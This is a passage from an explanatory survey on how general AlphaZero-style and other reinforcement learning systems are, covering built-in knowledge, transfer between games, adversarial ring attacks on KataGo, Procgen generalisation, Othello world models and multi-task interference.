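Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to David Hume's argument that all reasoning from past to future relies on one assumption nobody can prove, that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that Hume had changed the order of the quantifiers, as if "every lock has a key" implied "one key opens every lock". Every such inference needs some assumption, but they need not all share the same one.

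AlphaZero is also a learning algorithm with a few parts that must be supplied for each task. For each game, DeepMind supplied the rules and the formats for positions and moves, and left the rest nearly unchanged. Such an algorithm can be general even if every model it trains is specialised, but its generality is less impressive if much of the work went into the task-specific parts.

### How much AlphaZero starts with

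DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, considers this an overstatement. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, writes the abilities of any system, human or artificial, as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing information, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and only a minimal *a*, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

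Marcus argues that DeepMind's programs start with much more built in. Programmers wrote the tree search, so the networks did not have to learn it. The networks also use *convolution*, which applies the same small filter everywhere on the board, so a pattern learned in one corner is recognisable in another. The programs also receive the rules and the layout of the board. Deciding what to leave out can require knowledge too, as when DeepMind dropped AlphaGo Zero's rotated and mirrored positions.

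Marcus compares AlphaGo with the program DeepMind built for Atari games in 2015. That program had no rules or tree search, and received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions. Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go, and concludes that the extra structure explains part of AlphaGo's success. The conclusion is plausible, but he had no experiment to support it.

Silver and colleagues had already published an inventory of AlphaZero's domain knowledge. It has five items: the grid-shaped format of the inputs and outputs, the rules as used in the search, the rules as used to encode positions and moves, the typical number of legal moves (which sets the exploration noise) and a maximum length for games. It overlaps with Marcus's list but is not the same:

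| Built-in element | Marcus | Silver and colleagues | In MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules inside the search | listed | listed | mostly replaced by a learned model |
| Formats matched to the board | listed | listed | kept for board games |
| Noise scaled to the number of moves | not listed | listed | kept for board games |
| Convolution | listed | only as a match to the grid | kept |
| Tree search | listed | not listed | kept |

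The main disagreement is about tree search, which Silver and colleagues call domain-independent. It contains no facts about chess, so they have a point. But it does assume that a task consists of separate moves and that looking ahead is worth the effort, which suits some tasks much better than others. Tree search is therefore an inductive bias even if it is not knowledge of a particular game. (Marcus also counts the rules as built in, although they belong to D.)

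A network design can work well on data that it does not match, as with the tables that Goldblum and colleagues turned into pictures. Chess is another example. Silver and colleagues say that convolution suits Go better than chess. In Go, a group of stones follows the same rules anywhere on the board, and mostly the neighbouring points matter. In chess, a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero used convolution and still beat the best chess program.

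Marcus predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. In 2019, MuZero handled both. It kept the tree search and convolution and added a network that predicts the effects of moves, so Marcus was right that the general machinery (a in his notation) would grow. He was wrong about the built-in knowledge of individual games (k), which shrank because the search no longer needed their rules.

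### What a task must offer

Marcus thought that AlphaZero's mechanisms might well be enough for "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games", and perhaps for little else. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reported that researchers were struggling to use such systems outside games. The method depends on several conditions that board games meet, and later programs do without some of them.

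The most basic condition is that a program must be able to work out a score, z, for every attempt, because training compares v with z. Chess has checkmate, but no such rule exists for a good novel or a fair court judgment. Some problems that don't look like games can be turned into games with a little ingenuity. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for quicker ways to multiply grids of numbers into a single-player game, and a program based on AlphaZero found new methods. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) did the same for short routines that sort lists. In both cases, people had to find a suitable game, and a list of hyperparameters doesn't include that work.

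The method also needs a very large number of attempts. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. A single robot that needed one minute per attempt would take 84 years to make as many. MuZero saw 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. Even MuZero Reanalyze, a version designed to use less data, needed about 39 days' worth. A simulator makes this many attempts feasible, but many practical tasks have no accurate simulator, and real attempts can be slow, expensive or dangerous. MuZero can plan without a simulator, but it still needs an environment to train in.

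The original programs also assume a modest number of separate actions. AlphaZero's chess network assigns a probability to each of 4,672 possible moves. A robot arm with seven joints and only ten settings per joint has ten million possible actions, and real joints move continuously. DeepMind's Sampled MuZero (2021) handles such cases by searching only a small sample of the actions.

Chance is a problem for MuZero because its dynamics function predicts exactly one next state for each action, but a dice roll can lead to several. Schrittwieser and colleagues left this to future work, and Stochastic MuZero (2022) added chance events to the learned model. It plays backgammon and 2048, a number puzzle in which new tiles appear at random.

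Games with hidden information are harder. In chess, the search starts from a known position, but a poker player can't see the opponents' cards. The value of a bet also depends on how often the player makes the same bet with weak cards, so evaluating one hand at a time is not enough. Student of Games, which DeepMind first described in 2021, handles such games by combining self-play and tree search with methods from game theory. It plays poker and Scotland Yard, a board game about a hidden fugitive, as well as chess and Go, although it is weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

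These variants greatly widen the range of suitable tasks, though all of them still need a score and plenty of practice. Each is also a modified algorithm, so their combined successes do not measure how general any single one is.

### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Engineers usually have to retune a reinforcement learning algorithm when they move it to a new kind of task, such as from video games to robots. Results that depend on this tuning can make an algorithm look more general than it is, because people have in effect chosen a different version of the algorithm for each kind of task.

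Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tried to remove this step in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). DreamerV3, the third version of their Dreamer algorithm, learned more than 150 tasks in eight domains with one fixed set of hyperparameters. The tasks include Atari games, simulated robots, games with randomly generated levels, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft, an open-world building game. They report that DreamerV3 outperformed methods designed and tuned for particular domains. Each agent trained on a single graphics processor.

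Dreamer trains three networks together. A *world model* compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the next code and the reward for a given action. A *critic* estimates the total reward to come, much like v in AlphaZero. An *actor* chooses the actions. The actor and critic learn from 16-step sequences imagined by the world model, so much of their practice takes place outside the real environment. When it plays, Dreamer uses the actor's choice without searching ahead. None of the eight domains consists of board games like chess, where AlphaZero gets much of its strength from search.

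The main obstacle to a single configuration is that rewards differ enormously in scale between tasks. Dreamer therefore predicts a compressed version of large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

This turns the 21 points of a perfect game of Pong into 3.1, and MuZero's score of 1.6 million in Atlantis into 14.3. Small values hardly change and negative values keep their sign, unlike with an ordinary logarithm.

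To encourage exploration, Dreamer gives its actor a small bonus for varying its actions, but the right size for the bonus depends on how large the rewards are. Dreamer therefore measures the range S between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns (total rewards) and divides returns by S or by 1, whichever is larger. If rewards are so rare that S is only 0.01, it divides by 1, because dividing by 0.01 would make random errors a hundred times larger. The weight of the bonus can then stay at 0.0003 for every task.

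Minecraft was the hardest test. To find a diamond, a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools in the right order, with few rewards along the way. Earlier programs had relied on recordings of human players or on a sequence of lessons that researchers designed. Dreamer was the first to collect diamonds without either. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025), a paper on adding a transformer to Dreamer, notes that Dreamer succeeds only occasionally and suggests that its world model may not retain enough information over long periods.

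The single configuration is strong evidence that the algorithm is general, but the test tasks seem to have influenced its design. Hafner and colleagues tried other ways to balance exploration and rejected them because no fixed setting was stable in all the domains. Performance on an entirely new kind of task could therefore be worse. The project also did not produce one agent for 150 tasks. The 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, lists a single world model for many domains as a goal for future research.

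### A learning rule discovered by a computer

A stricter test of generality uses tasks that had no influence on the algorithm. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reported such a test in *Nature*, for a learning rule discovered by a computer. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to discover such a rule. At that time, it was still an open question whether a computer could find replacements for basic ingredients such as the value estimate v.

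People chose the loss that AlphaZero's training reduces, but in the newer system, DiscoRL, a neural network computes it. This *meta-network* receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Its weights start random, so at first it is useless as a learning rule. A large population of agents then trains with it, each in its own environment. The system measures how well the agents do and adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained with it would do better. After many rounds, the meta-network is an effective learning rule that researchers can use to train new agents in other environments.

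The agents also make some predictions whose meaning the researchers did not define in advance, and the meta-network can learn to use them. In the finished rule, some of these predictions signaled that a large reward was coming or how varied the agent's later actions would be.

Oh and colleagues produced two versions of the rule:

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | New environments used for testing |
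|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. Crafter is a simplified game similar to Minecraft, NetHack is a long and difficult dungeon game, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

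On Atari, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, higher than earlier rules designed by people, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, which keeps a few enormous scores from dominating it. But the rule was discovered on Atari, so this score is weak evidence of its generality, and the results on other environments are more informative. Oh and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including some with very different observations and actions from Atari's. It also worked for agents with far more parameters than those used to discover it, and it improved when the discovery process included more varied environments.

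DiscoRL adds a level to the equation A(D) = θ. With M for the discovery process,

M(D₁, D₂, …, D₅₇) = A

so the learning algorithm is itself the product of training, and its inductive bias comes partly from the 57 games. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to M as well. Wolpert makes the same point about a scientist who uses data to choose between algorithms, since the scientist's whole procedure is just another learning algorithm. Oh and colleagues' new environments were also all simulated, with a score and unlimited practice, so success there is not evidence about tasks without them.

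The learning algorithm carries over from Atari to Sokoban, but no playing skill does, so an agent still has to train on Sokoban to play it.

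## How narrow a trained game network is

A trained game network can fail at another game for two reasons. *Interface narrowness* means that the network cannot take in the game's positions or output its moves. AlphaZero's chess network has no input for a 19 by 19 board and no output for placing a stone, so it cannot play Go at all. *Learned narrowness* means that the network can handle the positions and moves but plays badly.

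A network's narrow input and output formats are not evidence about what it has learned, because people choose those formats before training starts. Researchers can test whether any skill carries over only by using a second game that the network can at least attempt.

### Board games in a shared format

Game networks often end in layers that connect every square to every possible move with a separate weight, which ties them to one board size. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) instead used convolution all the way to the move outputs, so their networks accept boards of any size.

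Pieces and moves still differ between games. To match them, Soemers and colleagues used Ludii, a collection of more than 500 games that describes all positions in a consistent way. For example, the plane that marks the first player's stones in Hex corresponds to a plane in Go, so the weights for that plane can be copied between the two networks. The new design also played better than the usual one in most of the games they tried. Engineers can therefore remove some interface narrowness through design choices before training starts.

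Once the interface was no longer an obstacle, the researchers could measure how narrow training had made the networks. They trained each network for 20 hours on one game, moved it to a second game, and had it play against a specialist that had trained for 20 hours on that second game. They repeated the match after training the transferred network for 20 hours on the second game. A result of 50% means that the transferred network was as strong as the specialist.

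| Trained on | Moved to | Wins without further training | Wins after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 19×19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Gomoku | Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Breakthrough, square board | Breakthrough, hexagonal board | 1% | 55% |

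A player wins Hex by connecting two opposite sides of the board, and loses Misère Hex by making the same connection. The two games have the same board, stones and legal moves, but the network trained on each one lost every game of the other. This is probably because a Hex network gives high values to exactly the positions that a Misère player should avoid.

After further training on Misère Hex, the network first trained on Hex beat the Misère specialist in 98% of games. The Hex training must have given it something useful, perhaps a way of recognising connected stones, although this had not helped it win at Misère before the further training. Training on Misère first gave no advantage to a network later trained on Hex.

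The 97% win rate for the transfer from Minishogi, a version of shogi on a five-by-five board, to full shogi may reflect a weak opponent rather than the network's breadth. Games on larger boards last longer and need more computation, so the networks trained specifically for them got through less training in their 20 hours. This also helps explain why Hex networks did so well when moved to bigger boards and so badly when moved to smaller ones. Between distinct games, most win rates without further training were close to 0%.

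### Chess with other rules and starting positions

Many people would call chess with a small rule change the same game, and the interface hardly changes because the board and pieces stay the same. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues studied nine such changes with Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. One variant bans castling, another lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere, and a third lets players capture their own pieces. The researchers trained ten AlphaZero networks from scratch, one for ordinary chess and one for each variant, with the same hyperparameters and a million training steps each.

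This is good evidence about the scope of the algorithm. The study aimed to compare the variants as games for people, so it used a separately trained network for each one and was not designed to measure how well the ordinary chess network would play under new rules. It does suggest why that network might play poorly. The values of the pieces and the consequences of familiar moves differed between variants. For instance, when pawns can move only one square at a time, Black can safely put a knight on a square where, in ordinary chess, a two-square pawn advance would attack both knights at once.

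Chess networks that play without search provide a more direct test. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a nine-million-parameter transformer that reached a blitz rating of 2054 on the website Lichess. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows before the game, it reached only 1539. On a single Elo scale, a gap of that size would mean odds of nearly twenty to one in favor of the stronger player, although Lichess rates the two games separately.

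Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a larger network, with 270 million parameters, to choose the same moves as Stockfish. They first took about 528 million positions and removed those that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as positions with three white queens. They then tested the network on the kinds of position they had removed, on Chess960, and on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network could read all these positions and name moves in them, because it takes a position as a line of text and identifies a move by its squares.

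| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players it outranked | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

The other five players in each tournament were weakened versions of Stockfish or, for Horde, of a related program. The network nearly always made legal moves, even though nothing in the set-up forced it to. Its ability to make legal moves carried over to artificial boards much better than its ability to choose good ones. On boards with as many as 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were still legal, but it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary positions.

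The Chess960 results seem to conflict, since the network dropped two places in the tournament but kept its rating on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that many human players also become weaker when they cannot rely on memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for the best move as before. This would also fit the smaller network's result, because its Chess960 rating came from games against other programs.

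### Atari games with small changes

*Schema Networks* (Kansky et al., 2017) changed details of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. It trained agents on the standard game with A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm that does not use search, then tested them on the altered games without further training. One version of A3C received only the screen image, and another also received labels for the objects in it. The table gives average scores.

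| Change to Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C with object labels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Schema Networks, the researchers' own method, learn how objects affect one another and plan with that knowledge. They scored 36.3 on standard Breakout, so raising the paddle did not lower their score. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so readers cannot calculate how much the changes lowered its score. The A3C agents had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later studies commonly use, which may partly explain their low scores.

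Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided both problems. Their agents had trained on 200 million frames, and they compared the agents' scores before and after each change. The experiments test the generality of the trained agents, not of the algorithms.

The researchers made about 30 variations of 17 Atari games by altering values in the memory of the running games. Most of the variations were easier than the originals. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they moved the protective shields sideways by one to three pixels. Overall scores fell for every algorithm they tested. In a separate study, 128 people practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried a variation of it. Blüml and colleagues report that these people adapted far better than the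 agents.

In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learned to use it. In one variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The agents lose this cue and play worse, even though the ball is still visible.

The size of the effect depended on the agents' design. Agents trained with IMPALA, which used a more complex network than the others, still scored above the human reference level on average in the altered games. Agents that worked with a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost only about 20% of their performance.

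### What search can recover

AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game, so an engineer can update the rules in the search without changing the network. With enough simulations, the correct results of games finished in the search outweigh the network's mistaken estimates.

The difficulty is that the network still guides the search. In AlphaZero's scoring formula, a move that the search has not yet tried has Q = 0, which leaves a score of C · P · √N. Suppose that new rules turn a bad move into the best one, while the network's old favourite keeps a score of about 0.5. The number of simulations before the search first tries the new move then depends on the probability P that the network gives it:

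| Probability P of the new best move | Simulations before the first try |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 16 |
| 0.01 | about 1,400 |
| 0.001 | about 43,000 |

With the 800 simulations per move used in its training games, AlphaZero would miss the move in the second case. At the speed of its matches against Stockfish, it would have tried the move within a second even in the third case. But the first try only returns the network's value estimate v for the new position, which may also be wrong.

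In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) tested AlphaZero on a seven-by-seven board with one blocked square, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The starting player can always win with perfect play. After two weeks of training with the block in the centre, AlphaZero learned to win from there. When they moved the block one square diagonally, it could no longer win as the starting player. Raising the search from 100 to 1,000 simulations per move was not enough to fix this. Two conventional search programs with no trained network could still win after the change, so AlphaZero's network seems to have hindered it.

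Changes to the search can help much more than extra simulations. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero on small mazes where the route to the goal passes through gaps in two walls. In the hardest test, they moved each gap to the opposite side. The search had an exact map of the new maze, but standard AlphaZero hardly improved even with a relatively large number of simulations.

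The network still gave high values to squares near the old gaps. Walking into a wall carried no penalty and left the agent where it was, so the search could repeat the same useless step many times. Only the discount factor of 0.95 per step reduced the value of doing so, and it takes 14 steps to halve a value.

Tamassia and Böhmer then changed the search and kept the trained networks. The new search always follows the highest value, keeps its tree from one move to the next and cuts off any line that returns to an earlier square. It solved the swapped mazes almost perfectly with few simulations, but scored close to zero without the rule against returning. A player's competence after a change can thus depend heavily on the search, even when θ stays the same. However, these were tiny mazes with one player and no chance events, and a ban on going in circles suits mazes particularly well.

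In larger games, a moderate search with the correct rules may not be enough. Soemers and colleagues moved trained networks between games and gave them 800 simulations per move under the new rules. The Hex network still lost every game of Misère Hex to an opponent with the same amount of search. Search would probably help MuZero even less, because it plans with a learned model and an engineer could supply new rules only at the current position.

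### Blind spots in the trained game

A network can also fail badly at the game it trained on. Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such failures in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. In its search, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

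The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. For most of the game KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps, but not enough:

| Simulations per move by KataGo | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
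| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team copied its method after studying its games, and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. He won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would be almost certain to win.

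KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then won almost no games. After more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the ring attack when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. The first was KataGo's own programme of practice from attack positions, which had continued and grown. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to resist. They then trained new attackers against the improved programs:

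| Defence | New attack | Simulations by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 | tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | elongated ring | 512 | 81% |

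The attacker that won 81% of its games had used less than 5% of the defender's training computation. Each defence worked well against the attacks it was trained on but poorly against variations that people find easy to handle. In the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which has a different inductive bias. This program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks, so convolution is not the cause. They suspect the cause is self-play, because training only against similar opponents does little to make a program explore unusual positions.

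KataGo's victories over strong players are evidence of its skill in positions that arise when both sides try to play well, which are a small part of the positions the rules allow. An opponent willing to play strangely can steer the game into other positions, where KataGo's superhuman record is a poor guide to how it will play.

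## How the choice of training material sets a model's breadth

KataGo probably loses to ring attacks because such positions rarely came up in its practice games, so its training material limited it even within Go. To measure such effects, researchers keep the learning algorithm the same, change what it learns from, and test the resulting models on tasks that none of them practised. Video games with computer-generated levels suit these experiments because a program can make as many different levels as needed.

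### More levels of one game

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past pits, saws and monsters to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm without tree search. Most groups of agents practised on a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one group got a new level in every episode. All trained for 256 million time steps, so agents with more levels had less practice on each one. The researchers ran the experiment with a small three-layer network and again with a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed.

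| Levels in training | Small network, practised levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

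After training on 100 levels, the agents completed nearly all of them but only two thirds of new ones. Even that second result is less impressive than it looks, because a program choosing at random between moving right and jumping right completes about 62% of CoinRun levels (Kanagawa and Kaneko, 2019, *Rogue-Gym*).

The deeper of the two networks did better on new levels only when the training material was varied enough. The two did equally well after training on 100 levels, but the deeper one was 15 points ahead after training on 2,000.

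The number of training levels an agent needs to do as well on new levels as on practised ones depends on the game. In a maze game, agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes. In CoinRun-Platforms, where the agent has to explore a larger level and collect several coins, 25,600 levels were enough. Scores on the practised levels first fell, from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, and then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The researchers attribute the rise to a large, varied set working as a curriculum, in which skills from some levels help with others.

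In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels that includes a harder version of CoinRun. They trained PPO agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. With small training sets, the agents did much better on levels they had trained on than on new ones in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

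In another Procgen experiment, the levels always came in the same order, much as they do in Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to make good progress, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Too little variety can even prevent learning. For eight of the games, the researchers picked a single difficult level and trained PPO on it, and PPO still scored zero after 200 million steps.

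A score on new levels also needs a baseline. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) measured the score of random play on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight games, for only eight million steps, and tested them on 100 new levels. Such agents normally sample each action from the network's output probabilities. The last column of the table shows results for the same networks when they always take the most probable action.

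| Game | Random play | Action drawn from the probabilities | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.7 | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| FruitBot | −2.7 | 22.9 | 25.8 |
| CoinRun | 3.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Miner | 1.2 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Heist | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

In Miner, the same networks score either five times or half as much as random play, depending on how the program selects actions. In Heist, where the player must find keys for coloured locks in a maze, agents trained on 200 levels showed no detectable skill on new ones. Training for 25 million steps raised their score on those 200 levels to 6.9, compared with 3.5 for random play, but did not change their score on new levels.

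Rogue-Gym gives a similar result for much smaller training sets. Its players explore randomly generated dungeons, collecting gold and looking for the stairs to the next floor. Kanagawa and Kaneko trained several versions of PPO on 10 dungeons and tested them on 1,000 others. On the new dungeons, most versions did better than random play early in training but worse than random by the end, while their scores on the 10 training dungeons kept improving. With 40 training dungeons, the standard version no longer got worse at new dungeons as training went on.

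### The same design with different content

Training on more levels makes a model more competent within one game, but training on different content can produce a different kind of model. A transformer that learns to predict the next *token*, meaning the next word or piece of a word, becomes a language model if it trains on ordinary text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer of this type only on games of Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over any opposing discs they trap. The games were written as lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The model received no rules, pictures of the board or objective of winning.

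The researchers compared two sets of games, one of about 112,000 championship games and the other of 20 million games of random legal moves. They also trained a second, much smaller network, called a *probe*, to predict from the transformer's internal activity whether each square was empty or held a black or white piece.

| Training material | Illegal moves | Lowest error of the probe, per square |
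|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The transformer had therefore formed something like a picture of the board from lists of moves alone. When Li and colleagues altered its internal activity so that the probe reported a different disc on a square, the predicted moves tended to change to match the altered board. Memorised games cannot explain its accuracy. The researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new transformer on games that began with the other three, and still only 0.02% of its predicted moves were illegal.

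The network trained on random games learned the rules better than the one trained on championship games, but it also had about 180 times as many games, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. Random games also contain no strategy, so a network can predict them perfectly by learning which moves are legal, without learning which are good.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to the much newer Qwen2.5, on the same game, Othello. All seven learned the game and the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar. In this case, the training material influenced what the models learned more than the differences between their designs did.

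The searchless chess transformers from the previous section also have a similar design to language models. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* took its training positions from ten million human games. Stockfish estimated the moving player's chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion examples. The transformer learned to predict these estimates, and a program plays by picking the move with the highest prediction. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

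The same researchers tested a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, at chess. It played at 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5% of a set of chess puzzles, presumably because its training text included written records of games. The largest chess transformer solved 95.4%, and even a version with nine million parameters solved 88.9%. The language model was therefore much weaker at chess, but it could also write an essay, which the chess transformers cannot do at any size. (As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) still listed no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning about chess in words.)

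Training material can also have gaps within its own subject. A newer chess transformer, from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, learned from games that an AlphaZero-style program played against itself using search. The transformer plays without search, so it makes weaker moves and reaches positions that are rare in its training games, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out. The paper's remedy is to train the transformer further on games it plays against itself without search.

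### Several tasks in one network

If the training material determines what a model can do, the obvious way to broaden the model is to train it on several tasks. This is difficult because all the tasks then have to share one set of parameters.

Suppose a network has a single parameter, w, and always outputs w. The correct output is 2 for task A and 6 for task B, and the loss on each is the squared error. Training on A alone gives w = 2 and training on B alone gives w = 6, each with zero loss. Training on both gives w = 4, with a loss of 4 on each task. At that point, any change to w that helps one task harms the other, which is called *interference*.

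If the network trains on A first and then on B alone, w ends at 6 and the loss on A rises to 16. Researchers often call this *catastrophic forgetting* because it can be so complete.

A larger network removes the interference in this example but not the forgetting. Suppose the network adds a second parameter, b, to its output whenever the input is marked as task B. Joint training can then reach w = 2 and b = 4, which gives the correct output for both tasks. But if training on A comes first, it leaves w = 2 and b = 0. Further training on B alone moves both parameters by the same amount, to w = 4 and b = 2. The output for B is now correct, but the loss on A is 4 because nothing in the examples of B kept w at 2. Including examples of A in the later training would fix this. A model's scope can therefore depend on the order of its training material as well as on its content.

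In real networks, researchers measure interference by comparing the tasks' *gradients*. A gradient lists, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

cos(g_A, g_B) = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

The cosine is 1 when the tasks call for the same change, 0 when the changes are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed, as at w = 4 above. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) reports these cosines for a network that analyses photographs of rooms in several ways at once. Giving each task its own settings for rescaling the network's signals moved many of the cosines close to 0. The paper also warns that less conflict does not guarantee better results.

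Sharing parameters across tasks can make a network worse at a task than a separate network trained on that task alone. Researchers call this *negative transfer*. According to *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026), it can happen when the tasks' objectives are poorly matched or when the network is too small for all of them. One established remedy removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's gradient.

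*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much tasks interfere with each other when a language model trains on several of them with reinforcement learning. The model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, and the interference between tasks i and j is at most V_i × V_j, where V measures how much the attempts within a group vary. More varied attempts help a model discover unusual solutions to a single task, but they also raise this limit. In the paper's experiments, joint training worked best with a moderate amount of randomness.

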